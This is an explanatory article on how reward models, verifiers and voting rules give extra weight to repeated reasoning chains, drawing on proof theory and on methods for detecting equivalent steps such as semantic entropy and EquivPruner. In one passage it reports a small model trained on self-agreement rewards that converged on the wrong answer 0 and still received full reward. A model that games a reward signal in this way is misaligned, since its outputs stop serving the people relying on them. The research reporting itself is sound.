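# Double counting of equivalent reasoning chains by reward models and learned verifiers

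## What does it mean for a reward model to count the same reasoning twice?

A reward model is a neural network trained to score a language model's output. When that output is step-by-step reasoning, such as a solution to a math problem, the score usually estimates whether the reasoning or its final answer is correct, and the reward model is often called a verifier. Developers use the scores to choose one answer among many, to guide a search for a solution, and to train the language model. In each of these uses, the same argument can appear several times in different words. Double counting means giving an argument extra weight because it is repeated when, for the purpose at hand, it should count only once.

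The copies come from the way language models produce text. A model writes a reasoning chain (a step-by-step derivation that ends in an answer or a proved statement) one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. Two runs on the same problem therefore usually give different texts, but the argument in them may be the same. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the usual way to control this variation, which is to divide the model's raw token scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A high temperature flattens the probabilities, which makes the chains more varied but often less sound.

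Suppose a model writes eight reasoning chains for the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0, whose solutions are 2 and 3. Four of them use the quadratic formula, get (5 ± 1)/2, and differ only in wording. One factors the left side into (x − 2)(x − 3). The other three also use the formula but write −5 instead of 5 and get (−5 ± 1)/2.

| Reasoning | Chains | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic formula, correct | 4 | 2 and 3 |
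| Factoring | 1 | 2 and 3 |
| Quadratic formula with a sign error | 3 | −2 and −3 |

A plain count gives eight items, five for the right answer and three for the wrong one. A count by reasoning gives three items, two for the right answer and one for the wrong one. Each row of the table is an equivalence class, a set of chains that express the same reasoning, and the number of chains in it is its multiplicity. (A coarser standard, which looked only at strategy, would put the sign-error chains together with the correct uses of the formula.)

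Even a plain vote count has to treat equivalent answers, such as "x = 2 or 3" and "{3, 2}", as the same. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026), for instance, normalises numerical answers before counting votes. This merges equivalent answers without comparing the reasoning behind them.

### What the scorers put out

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole chain. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common training method, in which developers label each training solution by whether its final answer is right and train the network to predict the label. But bad reasoning sometimes ends in a right answer. Xiao and Zhu give the example of a chain for the equation 2x + 4 = 10 in which the first step is that x must be half of 10, which is 5, and the next subtracts 2 to get 3. An ORM may well give this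 chain a high score because the answer is correct, even though the argument is nonsense.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a reasoning chain, given the problem and the steps before it. Some developers train the PRM on labels for whether the step is itself correct. Others train it on an estimate of how often chains that continue from that step reach the right answer, which they get by having a model finish the chain many times. An aggregation rule then combines the step scores into one score for the chain. It may take the lowest step score, the average, the product or the score of the last step.

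A generative verifier is a language model that writes out an assessment before it gives a verdict. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) train one that marks each step of a solution correct or incorrect. In their example, it checks the surface area of a box with a small cube cut from one corner and works out that three new faces replace the three that were removed. Researchers commonly turn such text into a number by taking the model's probability for a word such as "correct" or "Yes". *Generative Verifiers* (2024) averages this number over several sampled assessments, because any single one may contain a mistake.

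A rule-based checker compares the final answer with a known one and returns pass or fail, without using a trained model. It passes five of the eight chains and fails three. It works only on problems with known answers, which is one reason developers train reward models.

### How scores turn into choices

The simplest procedure is best-of-N, which samples N chains and keeps the one with the highest score. Xiao and Zhu compare it to a teacher who marks the scratchpads of a whole class and picks the best student. Majority voting, or self-consistency, uses no scores and returns the most common answer, even if fewer than half of the chains reach it. Weighted voting adds up the scores of the chains that reach each answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Khalifa and colleagues use weighted voting in most of their best-of-N experiments, so the names overlap in practice.

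An example with invented scores shows how differently these rules respond to copies. Suppose an ORM gives 0.7 to each of the four correct formula chains, 0.9 to the factoring chain and 0.8 to each of the three chains with the sign error. All three rules then pick the right answer. Best-of-N picks the factoring chain, the majority vote is five to three, and the weighted vote is 4 × 0.7 + 0.9 = 3.7 against 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. If the sample instead contained six wordings of the sign error, each still scored 0.8, the majority vote would pick the wrong answer, six to five, and so would the weighted vote, 4.8 to 3.7. Best-of-N would still pick the factoring chain. A rule that averaged the scores inside each equivalence class and then added the class averages for each answer would give the right answer 1.6 and the wrong one 0.8 in both cases.

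Some weighted votes depend even more directly on the number of chains. *Critique to Verify* (2025) weights each chain by the share of written critiques that label it correct, plus a constant. If the constant is above zero, a chain that no critique labels correct still adds to its answer's total, and ten rewordings of it add ten times as much.

Search applies scores earlier, to unfinished chains. In beam search, a program extends a fixed number of partial chains, scores the new steps with a PRM and keeps the best few. If it keeps four, and four wordings of the quadratic formula score highest, it drops a chain that uses factoring before that chain reaches an answer. Xiao and Zhu give falling diversity as one reason the gains from more search soon level off.

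In reinforcement learning, the language model samples chains, a reward model or a checker scores them, and an algorithm uses the scores as rewards, adjusting the language model to make high-scoring chains more probable. Evaluators often measure the result with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled chains is correct.

### Where the counting happens

When the sign-error chains went from three to six in the example, the ORM gave each chain the same score as before, and the harm came from the vote. A scorer that reads one chain at a time cannot count across chains, because it has no information about how many others resemble the one it is reading. Most scorers for reasoning work this way. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing non-generative verifiers for scoring each candidate in isolation. With such a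 scorer, the counting must happen in the aggregation rule, the training algorithm or the data that trained the scorer.

The scorer may still be partly responsible. It may give different scores to two wordings of the same argument. Extra wordings then give that argument an advantage even under best-of-N, which does not add scores, because each wording is another chance at the highest score. Suppose each wording of the sign error independently has a 10 per cent chance of an unusually high score above 0.9, enough to beat the factoring chain. With three wordings, the chance that at least one beats it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. With six, it is about 47 per cent.

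Some scorers read several chains together. *Mid-Harness* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer terminal, compares ways of choosing among candidate actions. For eight candidates, a verifier that scores them one at a time needs eight calls, one that compares every pair needs 28, and one that reads the full list in a single prompt needs one. A verifier that reads the full list could in principle detect copies and discount them, or score them higher because there are more of them.

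The verifier that Kim and colleagues propose goes furthest in this direction. It takes as input the internal representations of all the sampled answers and the fraction of chains whose answer matches the one being judged, which in the running example would be 5/8 for the right answer. It then averages its raw scores over all chains with equivalent answers before converting the result into a probability. Because the scores are averaged rather than summed, an extra copy does not automatically raise the result, but the number of copies can still affect the score through the agreement fraction, in whatever way the verifier learned in training. On mathematics benchmarks, the method raised accuracy in choosing among 64 chains by up to 6 per cent over strong baselines, so information about the rest of the sample does help a scorer. But the fraction measures agreement only between final answers,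 so it is 5/8 whether the five chains contain five different arguments or the same one.

### Three places where copies enter

A single chain can also contain copies, as when a model restates a step or checks the same sum again. A PRM's input then includes the earlier steps, and the effect on the chain's score depends on how the PRM scores the repeat and on the aggregation rule. For example, three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 average 0.77. If the chain repeats its first step three more times and each repeat also scores 0.9, the minimum stays at 0.5, but the average rises to 0.83 even though the second step is as doubtful as before.

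Copies can also appear in the same sample, as in the eight chains. Voting counts each copy when choosing an answer, and training algorithms count each copy when updating the model. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), for example, compares each chain's reward with the average of its group, and every copy is included in the comparison. The count can also determine the reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small language model trained on science problems with agreement among its own answers as the reward. Late in training, it answered 0 to a question about a sugar solution, after its reasoning had correctly reached 68.4 grams, and 0 again to a question about a spinning wheel. All its chains agreed, so all received the full reward. The chains were copies in their answers, not their arguments, and the reward came from agreement alone, without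 a learned scorer.

Finally, the data used to train the scorer can contain near-duplicates. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies this problem for reward models that learn from human preferences between pairs of answers, though not for reasoning chains specifically. The standard method fits the rewards that make the observed choices most likely, with a penalty on large rewards. It ranks answers by their average win rates, so the ranking depends on which other answers are in the dataset. Suppose people prefer answer A to B in 60 per cent of comparisons, A to C in 80 per cent, and B to C in 90 per cent. A's win rates against the others add up to 1.4 and B's to 1.3, so A ranks first. Adding two near-copies of C to the dataset changes the sums to 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.0 for A and 0.4 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.1 for B. B then ranks first, even though people's opinions of A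 and B are the same as before.

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others in the dataset, and they prove that the reward function then changes only slightly when near-copies are added. In a case study using answers and preferences generated by language models, added copies changed the standard method's output significantly more than the weighted method's. The scores of a reward model trained in the standard way might therefore still reflect copies in its training data, even if it later scores each chain separately.

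### When extra weight is a mistake

Whether it is an error to give copies extra weight depends on what the count is for. If the goal is to find which answer the language model is most likely to give, all eight chains should count, because an answer's frequency in the sample estimates the total probability that the model assigns to it. The four wordings of the quadratic formula are four draws from the model, and discarding three would distort the estimate. But the four should count as one if the goal is to find how many distinct arguments support the answer.

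The usual argument for majority voting, which Xiao and Zhu give as an intuition, is that several different lines of reasoning often lead to the same correct answer, whereas mistakes tend to scatter. This is a reason to trust agreement between different arguments, but the vote rewards any agreement, including that of three chains that make the same mistake. The formal argument has the same gap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that the majority becomes certain to be right as the number of chains grows, assuming each chain is right independently of the others with a probability above one half.

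Some methods count repetition on purpose. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) merges the steps of many chains into one graph and records how many chains state each step. In one example, a vote between two answers ties five to five, and the method picks the answer whose steps more chains corroborate. The method uses repetition as evidence, so calling this double counting would require showing that the chains do not corroborate one another.

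Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, which is among the most direct treatments of the problem. They sort the outputs of N language-model agents into K distinct branches of reasoning (K ≤ N), so that rewordings count less as independent evidence. In the running example, N would be eight and K, ideally, three. A judge model then compares the branches where they diverge. The judge is still given the number of agents behind each branch, and Yang and colleagues warn that an ordinary instruction-following model may favor the more popular branch even when its evidence is weaker. They therefore train the judge on cases in which popularity does not predict correctness.

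Few studies address this question directly. Most of the evidence comes from neighbouring work on voting, search, process reward models, reinforcement learning and preference data, where copies are often treated as a side issue or as extra computation. *DeepPrune* (2025), for instance, aims to remove redundancy between parallel chains, but then takes an ordinary majority vote over the ones it keeps. It justifies the vote as common practice and as a way to compare fairly with rival methods.

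## When are two chains of reasoning the same?

The eight chains for x² − 5x + 6 = 0 count as three arguments only under one standard of comparison. Deciding whether a vote counted an argument twice requires a rule for when two chains are the same argument.

### Why logical equivalence is too coarse

In logic, the standard notion of sameness for statements is equivalence within a theory, which means that each statement follows from the other, given the theory's axioms. But this makes any two theorems equivalent, because a proof of either one from the axioms still works when the other is added as an assumption. In ordinary arithmetic, for example, "2 + 2 = 4" is equivalent to "there are infinitely many primes". Any two statements that can be refuted in the theory are also equivalent, because everything follows from a contradiction.

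A program that compared steps in this way would match all correct steps with each other, and all steps that contradict the problem with each other. It would sort the steps by truth, which a verifier is already meant to do, but would not identify which arguments are copies.

Comparing only the conclusions also fails, because it treats all valid derivations of a conclusion as the same. Došen, in *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization and Generality*, uses this point to distinguish proof theory from the rest of logic. Other logicians ask whether a conclusion follows from some assumptions, while proof theorists allow several different proofs that it does. Their subject would be trivial if any two of these proofs counted as one. Computer scientists face a similar question about programs. Shipman (2020), in *PhD position in proof theory at the University of Bath*, points out that two essentially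 different algorithms can calculate the same function, and that the proof that they agree may be much more complicated than the algorithms.

Proof theorists can even distinguish between statements that ordinary logic treats as equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof-Theoretic Semantics* gives the example of "A and B" and "A, and A implies B", each of which follows from the other. Suppose someone has a proof of A and a method for turning any proof of A into a proof of B. If they use these to prove "A and B" and then convert back, they still have the proof of A, but in place of the method they have only the one proof of B it produced. The two statements are therefore not interchangeable, even though they are equivalent.

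### A ladder of levels

Whether two chains are the same must therefore depend on their derivations, which can be compared at several levels. For each level, the table gives an example of two chains, or parts of chains, that would count as the same, and the number of distinct groups among the eight chains, assuming that the three with the sign error differ only in wording. A lemma is an intermediate result with its own proof, and inlining it means putting that proof directly where the result is used.

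| Level | Example of a merged pair | Groups among the eight |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | Two chains that match character for character | 8 |
| Same steps, reworded | "Subtract 4 from both sides" and "Take 4 away from each side" | 3 |
| Independent steps reordered | Working out b² − 4ac before 2a, or after it | 3 |
| Same inferences, with steps merged or lemmas inlined | Finding b² − 4ac = 1 first, or writing (5 ± √(25 − 24))/2 at once | 3 |
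| Same strategy | Factoring by finding two numbers with sum 5 and product 6, or by splitting −5x into −2x − 3x | 2 (seven chains and one) |
| Same answer | Factoring and the quadratic formula, both giving 2 and 3 | 2 (five chains and three) |

The first four levels are nested, so each merges everything the one before it merges. Neither of the last two merges everything the other does. A chain with the sign error uses the same strategy as the chains that apply the formula correctly but reaches a different answer, while the factoring chain reaches the correct answer by a different strategy.

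Reordering is the level that researchers in automatic sentence parsing have studied most precisely. A dependency parser builds a tree by linking each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. If the first and third words of a three-word sentence both depend on the second, the parser can attach them in either order and get the same tree. Cohen, Gómez-Rodríguez and Satta (2012), in *Elimination of Spurious Ambiguity in Transition-Based Dependency Parsing*, call this spurious ambiguity and remove it by allowing only one order of operations for each tree.

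When a parser can build the same tree in several orders, picking the most probable single derivation can give the wrong tree. Suppose one tree has a total probability of 0.6, split evenly over three orders, and another has a probability of 0.4, all in one order. The most probable derivation then gives the second tree, because each derivation of the first has a probability of only 0.2. The parser should instead add the probabilities of equivalent derivations, just as an estimate of a language model's most likely answer should count every copy of a reasoning chain.

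Strategy is the hardest level to define. The mailing-list message *Only one proof* discusses two computer-assisted proofs of the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough for any map. On whether the proofs are essentially the same, it answers "yes and no". Both find a set of configurations such that every map must contain at least one of them and no smallest counterexample can contain any. A reader who cares about how each proof carries out this central idea may still call them different. The message adds that the differences between two arguments will presumably seem smaller to a reader with a more powerful intellect.

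A vague standard may also fail to define equivalence classes, which require that if chain A is equivalent to B, and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Judgments of similarity can break this rule, because a series of small changes can turn one strategy into another.

### What proof theory offers

The mathematician David Hilbert raised the question around 1900. He listed 23 open problems in a paper that year and had meant to include a 24th, which survives only in a notebook. Thiele published the entry in *Hilbert's Twenty-Fourth Problem* and dates it to about 1901. Hilbert wanted criteria for the simplest proof of a theorem, and he held that under given conditions there could be only one. He wrote that a mathematician who has two proofs must keep working until they have derived each from the other or found which different conditions and aids the proofs use. In the running example, the aids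 clearly differ, since one argument relies on the quadratic formula and the other on the fact that a product is zero only if one of its factors is.

In 1971 the logician Dag Prawitz proposed a precise criterion for when two derivations represent the same proof, and credited it to Per Martin-Löf. It applies to natural deduction, a formal system in which each logical word, such as "and" or "for every", has rules for introducing it and rules for eliminating it. A detour is an introduction followed immediately by the matching elimination. A reduction removes a detour, and a derivation with no detours is in normal form. Prawitz's conjecture, as Došen quotes it, is that "two derivations represent the same proof if and only if they are equivalent". Two derivations are equivalent if reductions, run forwards or backwards, can turn one into the other. Došen compares the conjecture to the thesis that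 defines computable functions. Neither can be formally proved, because each matches a formal definition to an informal idea.

Here is a small case. The first derivation shows that 6² is a multiple of 4 by way of a general lemma:

1. Let k be any whole number.
2. (2k)² = 4k², which is a multiple of 4.
3. So for every whole number k, (2k)² is a multiple of 4.
4. Taking k = 3, 6² is a multiple of 4.

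The second derivation is direct:

1. (2 × 3)² = 4 × 3², which is a multiple of 4.
2. So 6² is a multiple of 4.

In the first derivation, step 3 introduces "for every" and step 4 immediately eliminates it. Replacing k with 3 in step 2 and deleting the general statement removes this detour and gives the second derivation, so the two are the same proof by Prawitz's criterion. A third chain, which calculates that 6² = 36 and that 36 = 4 × 9, has no general statement to remove, and this reduction does not merge it with the others.

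Deleting every redundancy, by cutting a derivation short wherever it reaches a statement it has already proved, would make all proofs of the same theorem equivalent. Any two proofs of a theorem A can be joined into a proof of "A and A", from which A follows. Cutting back to the left half gives the first proof and cutting back to the right half gives the second, so both are equivalent to the joined proof and hence to each other. Prawitz's reductions avoid this because the elimination rule specifies which half it takes. Language models often produce the same structure, for example when a chain solves the equation by factoring and then checks the answer with the formula. A program that treats such a chain as a copy of both the factoring argument and the formula argument has merged the two.

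Joachim Lambek suggested a different test at about the same time. It replaces the letters in a derivation with different letters wherever the rules allow, and treats two derivations as the same if they generalise in the same way. Suppose one derivation proves "p implies p" once and uses the result for both halves of "(p implies p) and (p implies p)", while another proves each half separately. Prawitz's criterion treats these as the same proof, but Lambek's treats them as different because only the second derivation generalises to "(p implies p) and (q implies q)". Došen thinks this casts some doubt on Prawitz's criterion.

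Došen also gives an argument in Prawitz's favor. In the logic of "and" and "implies", adding any further general law that equates derivations to the relation makes all derivations with the same assumptions and conclusion equal. So the relation cannot be missing any identities, unless every conclusion has only one proof from given assumptions.

Most objections to normalisation are that it discards something valuable. Solomon Feferman objected to the kind of reduction in the example about 6² because the derivation with the lemma contains a fact about every whole number that the direct one lacks. Prawitz replied that a proof is the result of applying operations to reach an end result, rather than a collection of sentences. Ayhan (2020) offers a way to accommodate both views by separating differences in wording, in meaning and in the proof that a derivation denotes. The two derivations about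 6² could then differ in meaning while denoting the same proof.

In a more striking example from Straßburger's *The Problem of Proof Identity*, removing the lemmas from Hillel Furstenberg's topological proof that there are infinitely many primes gives Euclid's ancient proof. Few mathematicians would say that the two proofs rest on the same idea. Inlining can also make a proof enormously longer, because each use of a lemma needs its own copy of the lemma's proof. Logicians have constructed proofs that fit on a page but would be too large for the universe without their lemmas. Straßburger therefore requires that two proofs count as the same only if their sizes are comparable, and that a computer can check whether they are the same in a reasonable time. Even ignoring the order of steps may fail the second requirement, since in some formal systems checking whether two proofs differ only in order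 is PSPACE-complete, and no efficient general method is known for such problems.

Classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false, raises further problems. Straßburger explains that the obvious extension of the algebraic theory of proofs to classical logic makes all proofs of a given conclusion from given assumptions equal. *Proof Identity*, a message on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, objects that normal forms can lose the point of a proof. If a proof establishes B by showing that it follows from A and also from not-A, its normal form omits the division into cases, which may have been the point. Cohen (2005), in a message of the same title, attributes part of the difficulty to people who extended Prawitz's claim beyond natural deduction.

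Straßburger favors combinatorial proofs, a method by Dominic Hughes that replaces the written derivation with a graph showing which parts of a formula justify which others. Derivations that differ only in the order of their rules or in the formal system used get the same graph. The method meets all of Straßburger's requirements for propositional logic, which deals only with whole statements joined by words such as "and" and "not". He left open whether it extends to "for every" and "there exists", which most mathematical reasoning needs.

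### Why informal chains are harder

Reasoning chains from language models leave much unstated, unlike formal derivations, which state every premise and use a known rule at every step. For example, a chain may go straight from (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 to "x = 2 or x = 3". The missing premise is probably that a product is zero only if one of its factors is, but the step could also rest on substituting 2 and 3 into the equation and knowing that a quadratic has at most two solutions. Anyone comparing two such chains has to fill in the missing premises first, and whether the chains count as the same depends on which premises they fill in.

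Models also backtrack. A model may start to complete the square, abandon the attempt and factor instead. If only the surviving argument matters, this chain is the same as one that factors from the start. But a PRM also scores the abandoned steps, so two chains with the same surviving argument may get different scores.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had similar difficulties in *EquivPruner* when they labeled pairs of steps that a language model had written during a search. Their definition of equivalence covers concepts, logical structure, notation and method. GPT-4o, which did most of the labeling, at first marked steps as equivalent when they reached the same conclusion under different conditions or the same answer by different procedures. They corrected this by adding examples to its instructions. They also included a label for pairs with too little information to decide. They found that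 two steps that differ as a whole often contain equivalent sentences, so comparing only whole steps can miss repetition within them.

Incorrect chains are harder still to compare. Normalisation does not cover false steps, because they are not instances of any valid rule. In the chains that contain (−5 ± 1)/2, b is −5, so the formula's −b should be 5. The error may be misstating the formula with b in place of −b, misreading b as 5, or working out −(−5) wrongly, and the text may be the same in all three cases. One could treat the false step as an extra premise and compare the chains as derivations from it, but the text does not show which false premise to add.

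Conversely, different arguments may contain the same mistake. A chain that factors the left side into (x + 2)(x + 3) reaches the same wrong answer, −2 and −3, by a different strategy. It counts as a new argument at most of the levels in the table, but it also gets a sign wrong. Whether it repeats the earlier mistake depends on whether "getting a sign wrong" is specific enough to identify a mistake.

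Proof theory does offer a possible way to reject one kind of bad argument. In naive set theory, a derivation of Russell's paradox follows the rules at every step and ends in a contradiction. Prawitz noticed that this derivation has no normal form, and Neil Tennant found the same for many other paradoxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the lack of a normal form as a possible criterion for rejecting such proofs. This criterion could help to recognise a flawed system of rules, but the sign error is a different problem because it breaks a rule of a sound system.

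### Which level suits which purpose

A verifier that judges validity needs a fine-grained equivalence relation. It should give the same verdict to a chain and its rewording, and to two chains that do independent steps in a different order. Grouping by strategy is too coarse, because it would give the same verdict to the four correct uses of the formula and the three with the sign error. Inlining a lemma keeps a valid argument valid, but the longer version may be harder to check, so a verifier might reasonably be less certain about it.

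The right level for weighing evidence depends on which mistake one is worried about. For a random arithmetic slip, a second chain that repeats the calculation is useful, even if it uses the same method. If the formula itself might be wrong or not apply, ten careful uses of it are worth little more than one and should count once. The factoring chain is then valuable because it can be right even if the formula is wrong. But strategy is only a proxy for this kind of independence, as the two routes to −2 and −3 show.

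Preserving variety also calls for a fairly coarse relation, and some training methods group chains by strategy for this reason. If a beam search merged only identical texts, reworded versions of the quadratic formula solution could still crowd out solutions that use factoring. But a program that keeps one chain per strategy might keep the formula chain with the sign error and discard all the correct formula chains. It would be safer to limit the number of chains per strategy to two or three, or to check the chains before choosing which to keep.

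One reason to use a fine relation is that its mistakes do less harm. It may leave some copies unmerged, which wastes computation and lets a popular argument keep some of its extra weight, but it rarely discards a distinct argument or merges a correct one with an incorrect one. However, language models can reword and rearrange an argument almost without limit, so a fine relation may miss most of the repetition that matters for a vote. A coarse relation would catch more of it. A program can use both. In the running example, it could first merge rewordings, which leaves three chains to check, reject the one with the sign error, and only then count strategies, which leaves two arguments for the right answer.

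## How is equivalence detected, and how reliably?

Programs that discount copies, and methods such as DeepPrune and *Reasoning Consensus*, must decide whether two texts express the same reasoning. Every method in use makes both false merges, which treat two different arguments as one, and false splits, which treat two versions of one argument as different.

### Comparing the wording

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Programs usually convert it to a ratio between 0 and 1, where 1 means identical texts, and merge pairs above a threshold. This is fast and needs no training, but it weights every character equally. "So by the quadratic formula, x = (5 ± 1)/2" differs by one character from the same sentence with −5. Their ratio is above 0.97, so most thresholds would merge the correct step with the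 sign error. "Subtract 4 from both sides" and "Take 4 away from each side" are the same step, but their ratio is below 0.6.

A program can also search for particular expressions. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) uses a fixed list of 27 cues, such as "substitute" and "Case 1".

Sentence embeddings can detect related meanings in texts that are worded differently. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match and equals 1 when they are the same. *GCoT-Decoding* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to group the final answers of several chains. It compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group and puts the answer in the first group where the similarity is at least 0.8. With Gemma-7B, this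 added 0.2 seconds per question and gave 21.8 per cent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Having a language model do the grouping added 8.3 seconds and gave 22.1 per cent.

But encoders respond strongly to topic. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, took 1,000 correct answers and changed only the key fact in each, as in "The capital of France is Madrid". The average similarity between the original and the contradictory version was 0.91, so a threshold of 0.8 would treat a typical pair as equivalent.

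Equivalence is harder to detect in mathematical solutions because they share so much text. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, compared correct solutions to the same problems and found a median word overlap of 61 per cent, much of it restated conditions, setup and answer formatting. In one case, two solutions used the discriminant (the b² − 4ac of the quadratic formula) with different algebra, while a third used another method but similar notation. Both embedding distance and a measure based on shared word pairs put the two discriminant solutions further apart than a pair that used different methods. Small rewordings, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, were enough to cause this kind of error.

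### Two-way entailment and semantic entropy

Another way to test for shared meaning is to ask whether each text implies, or entails, the other. Researchers had already used entailment to evaluate machine translations when Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, applied the two-way test to question answering to measure how unsure a language model is about its answer. Entropy, the usual measure, is zero when one output has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more outputs. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over texts is 0.94, but it falls to 0.33 after adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers. Kuhn and colleagues called this entropy over meanings semantic entropy.

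One method finds answers to merge with a small model trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. It puts the question in front of each answer and merges two answers only if the model judges that each entails the other. The method was right on 92.7 per cent of 300 hand-labelled examples from one question-answering dataset and about 95 per cent of 300 from another. At a very high sampling temperature, where many answers were nonsense, accuracy fell to 61 per cent in a sample of 100. The settings that produce the most varied answers can therefore also make equivalent answers hardest to detect.

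Later, *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) replaced the yes-or-no decision about equivalence with degrees of similarity, and proved that semantic entropy is a special case. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) corrected for meanings that a small sample misses, and compared ways of grouping answers with a human annotator's groups. On questions whose answers had several meanings, two-way entailment agreed with the annotator on 85 per cent of pairs. Embeddings agreed on 82 per cent when the program linked only answers within a cosine distance of 0.05 (a similarity of 0.95), but on 66 per cent when it allowed a distance of 0.15.

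Hoche and colleagues argue that the weak point is how answers are compared. Entailment models gave pairs such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris" an average score of only 0.29, falsely splitting equivalent answers because they differed in length. They therefore trained an encoder that reads the question with each answer and places correct answers close together and far from incorrect ones. Using it in existing uncertainty measures improved results in 120 of 126 settings.

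This training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. That is reasonable when the question asks for the capital of France, but on reasoning chains it would teach the encoder to merge solutions that use factoring with solutions that use the quadratic formula. Even a perfect entailment test would be too coarse, because it would merge "(x − 2)(x − 3) = 0" with the step that follows from it, "x = 2 or x = 3".

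### EquivPruner: a classifier trained on mathematical steps

EquivPruner removes duplicate steps while a program searches for a solution. Liu and colleagues count two steps as equivalent only if they match in concepts, logical structure, notation and method. For example, they treat two steps that find the amplitude of the same wave as different because the methods differ. The first step takes the distance from the midline to the maximum, 3 − 1 = 2, and the second takes half the distance from the minimum to the maximum, (3 − (−1))/2 = 2.

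Liu and colleagues built MathEquiv, a dataset of labelled pairs, from 7,500 problems in the training part of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They split the problems 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets before generating any steps, so no problem appears in two sets. They generated the steps during a beam search with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a language model specialised in mathematics, and kept only pairs with an edit-distance ratio between 0.75 and 0.99. GPT-4o then labelled 80,000 pairs for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing.

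The labels run from 4 (exactly equivalent) through 3 (likely equivalent), 2 (impossible to tell) and 1 (unlikely to be equivalent) to 0 (not equivalent). In early trials with only two labels, GPT-4o's judgments were inconsistent. To check the labels, Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a human on 20 random pairs at a time and added the human's label and reasoning to the instructions whenever the two differed. They also added counterexamples because GPT-4o at first tended to ignore differences in conditions and procedure. After three rounds, GPT-4o agreed with the human on all of 100 new pairs. This is a good result, but a true error rate of up to about 3 per cent could still produce it.

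GPT-4o is too slow to call at every point in a search, so a much smaller model, Longformer, was trained on its labels. The training had to handle pairs of steps that differ as a whole but contain equivalent sentences. In one such pair, both steps establish that u = 2 is a valid critical point, but one evaluates the function only there and the other also evaluates it at the boundary u = √3. The training method, expectation-maximisation, alternates between two operations. First, the current classifier estimates which sentences in the two steps are equivalent and removes those it is confident about. It then trains on what remains, which is more likely to contain the actual difference.

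In the table, precision is the share of merged pairs that are equivalent, recall is the share of equivalent pairs that the classifier merges, and F1 combines the two. GPT-5.1 supplied the labels for AIME, a harder mathematics competition.

| Test | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathEquiv, ordinary training | 79.40% | 84.01% | 83.75% | 83.88% |
| MathEquiv, expectation-maximisation | 82.97% | 85.45% | 86.97% | 86.20% |
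| AIME, expectation-maximisation | 75.40% | 91.03% | 67.62% | 77.60% |

The precision figures are high partly because most of the test pairs were equivalent. The scores in the second row imply that about 61 per cent were equivalent and that the classifier wrongly merged about 23 per cent of the rest. By the same calculation, it wrongly merged only about 11 per cent of the non-equivalent pairs on AIME, but it missed almost a third of the equivalent ones.

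The test also covers only pairs with similar wording. During a search, EquivPruner rejects any pair with an edit-distance ratio of 0.75 or less without running the classifier, so it would always treat "Subtract 4 from both sides" and "Take 4 away from each side" as different. False merges are more likely when steps are long. Liu and colleagues examined four cases, and the search trees in them had unusually long steps. In the pair about the critical point, for example, most of the text matches and only one clause differs.

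The main EquivPruner experiment used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial solutions and repeatedly extends the branches that look most promising. A PRM scored the steps. Whenever the language model proposed several next steps from the same point, EquivPruner kept one from each set of equivalent steps.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without pruning | Accuracy with pruning | Reduction in tokens |
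|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 96.44% | 96.59% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 83.40% | 84.00% | 30.5% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 83.78% | 85.06% | 38.0% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 36.60% | 37.40% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 91.05% | 90.75% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 75.60% | 75.60% | 21.7% |

Token use falls sharply in every row, so a substantial part of the original search was duplicate work. The changes in accuracy are mostly too small to mean much. The 7B Qwen model solves two more of the 1,319 problems on GSM8K and three more of the 500 on MATH. The fall for the 1.5B model is four problems.

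Beam search tests more directly whether copies displace better partial solutions, because it keeps only a few at a time. With a beam width of three, pruning copies raised the number of problems solved by one on each of GSM8K, MATH and AIME, and the number of tokens hardly changed. Either copies rarely displaced a useful partial solution, or the classifier missed the copies that did.

The largest gain was on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, where accuracy rose from 19.5 to 29.3 per cent. But token use fell by only 4 per cent, and the classifier had been trained only on mathematical steps, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from removing duplicates.

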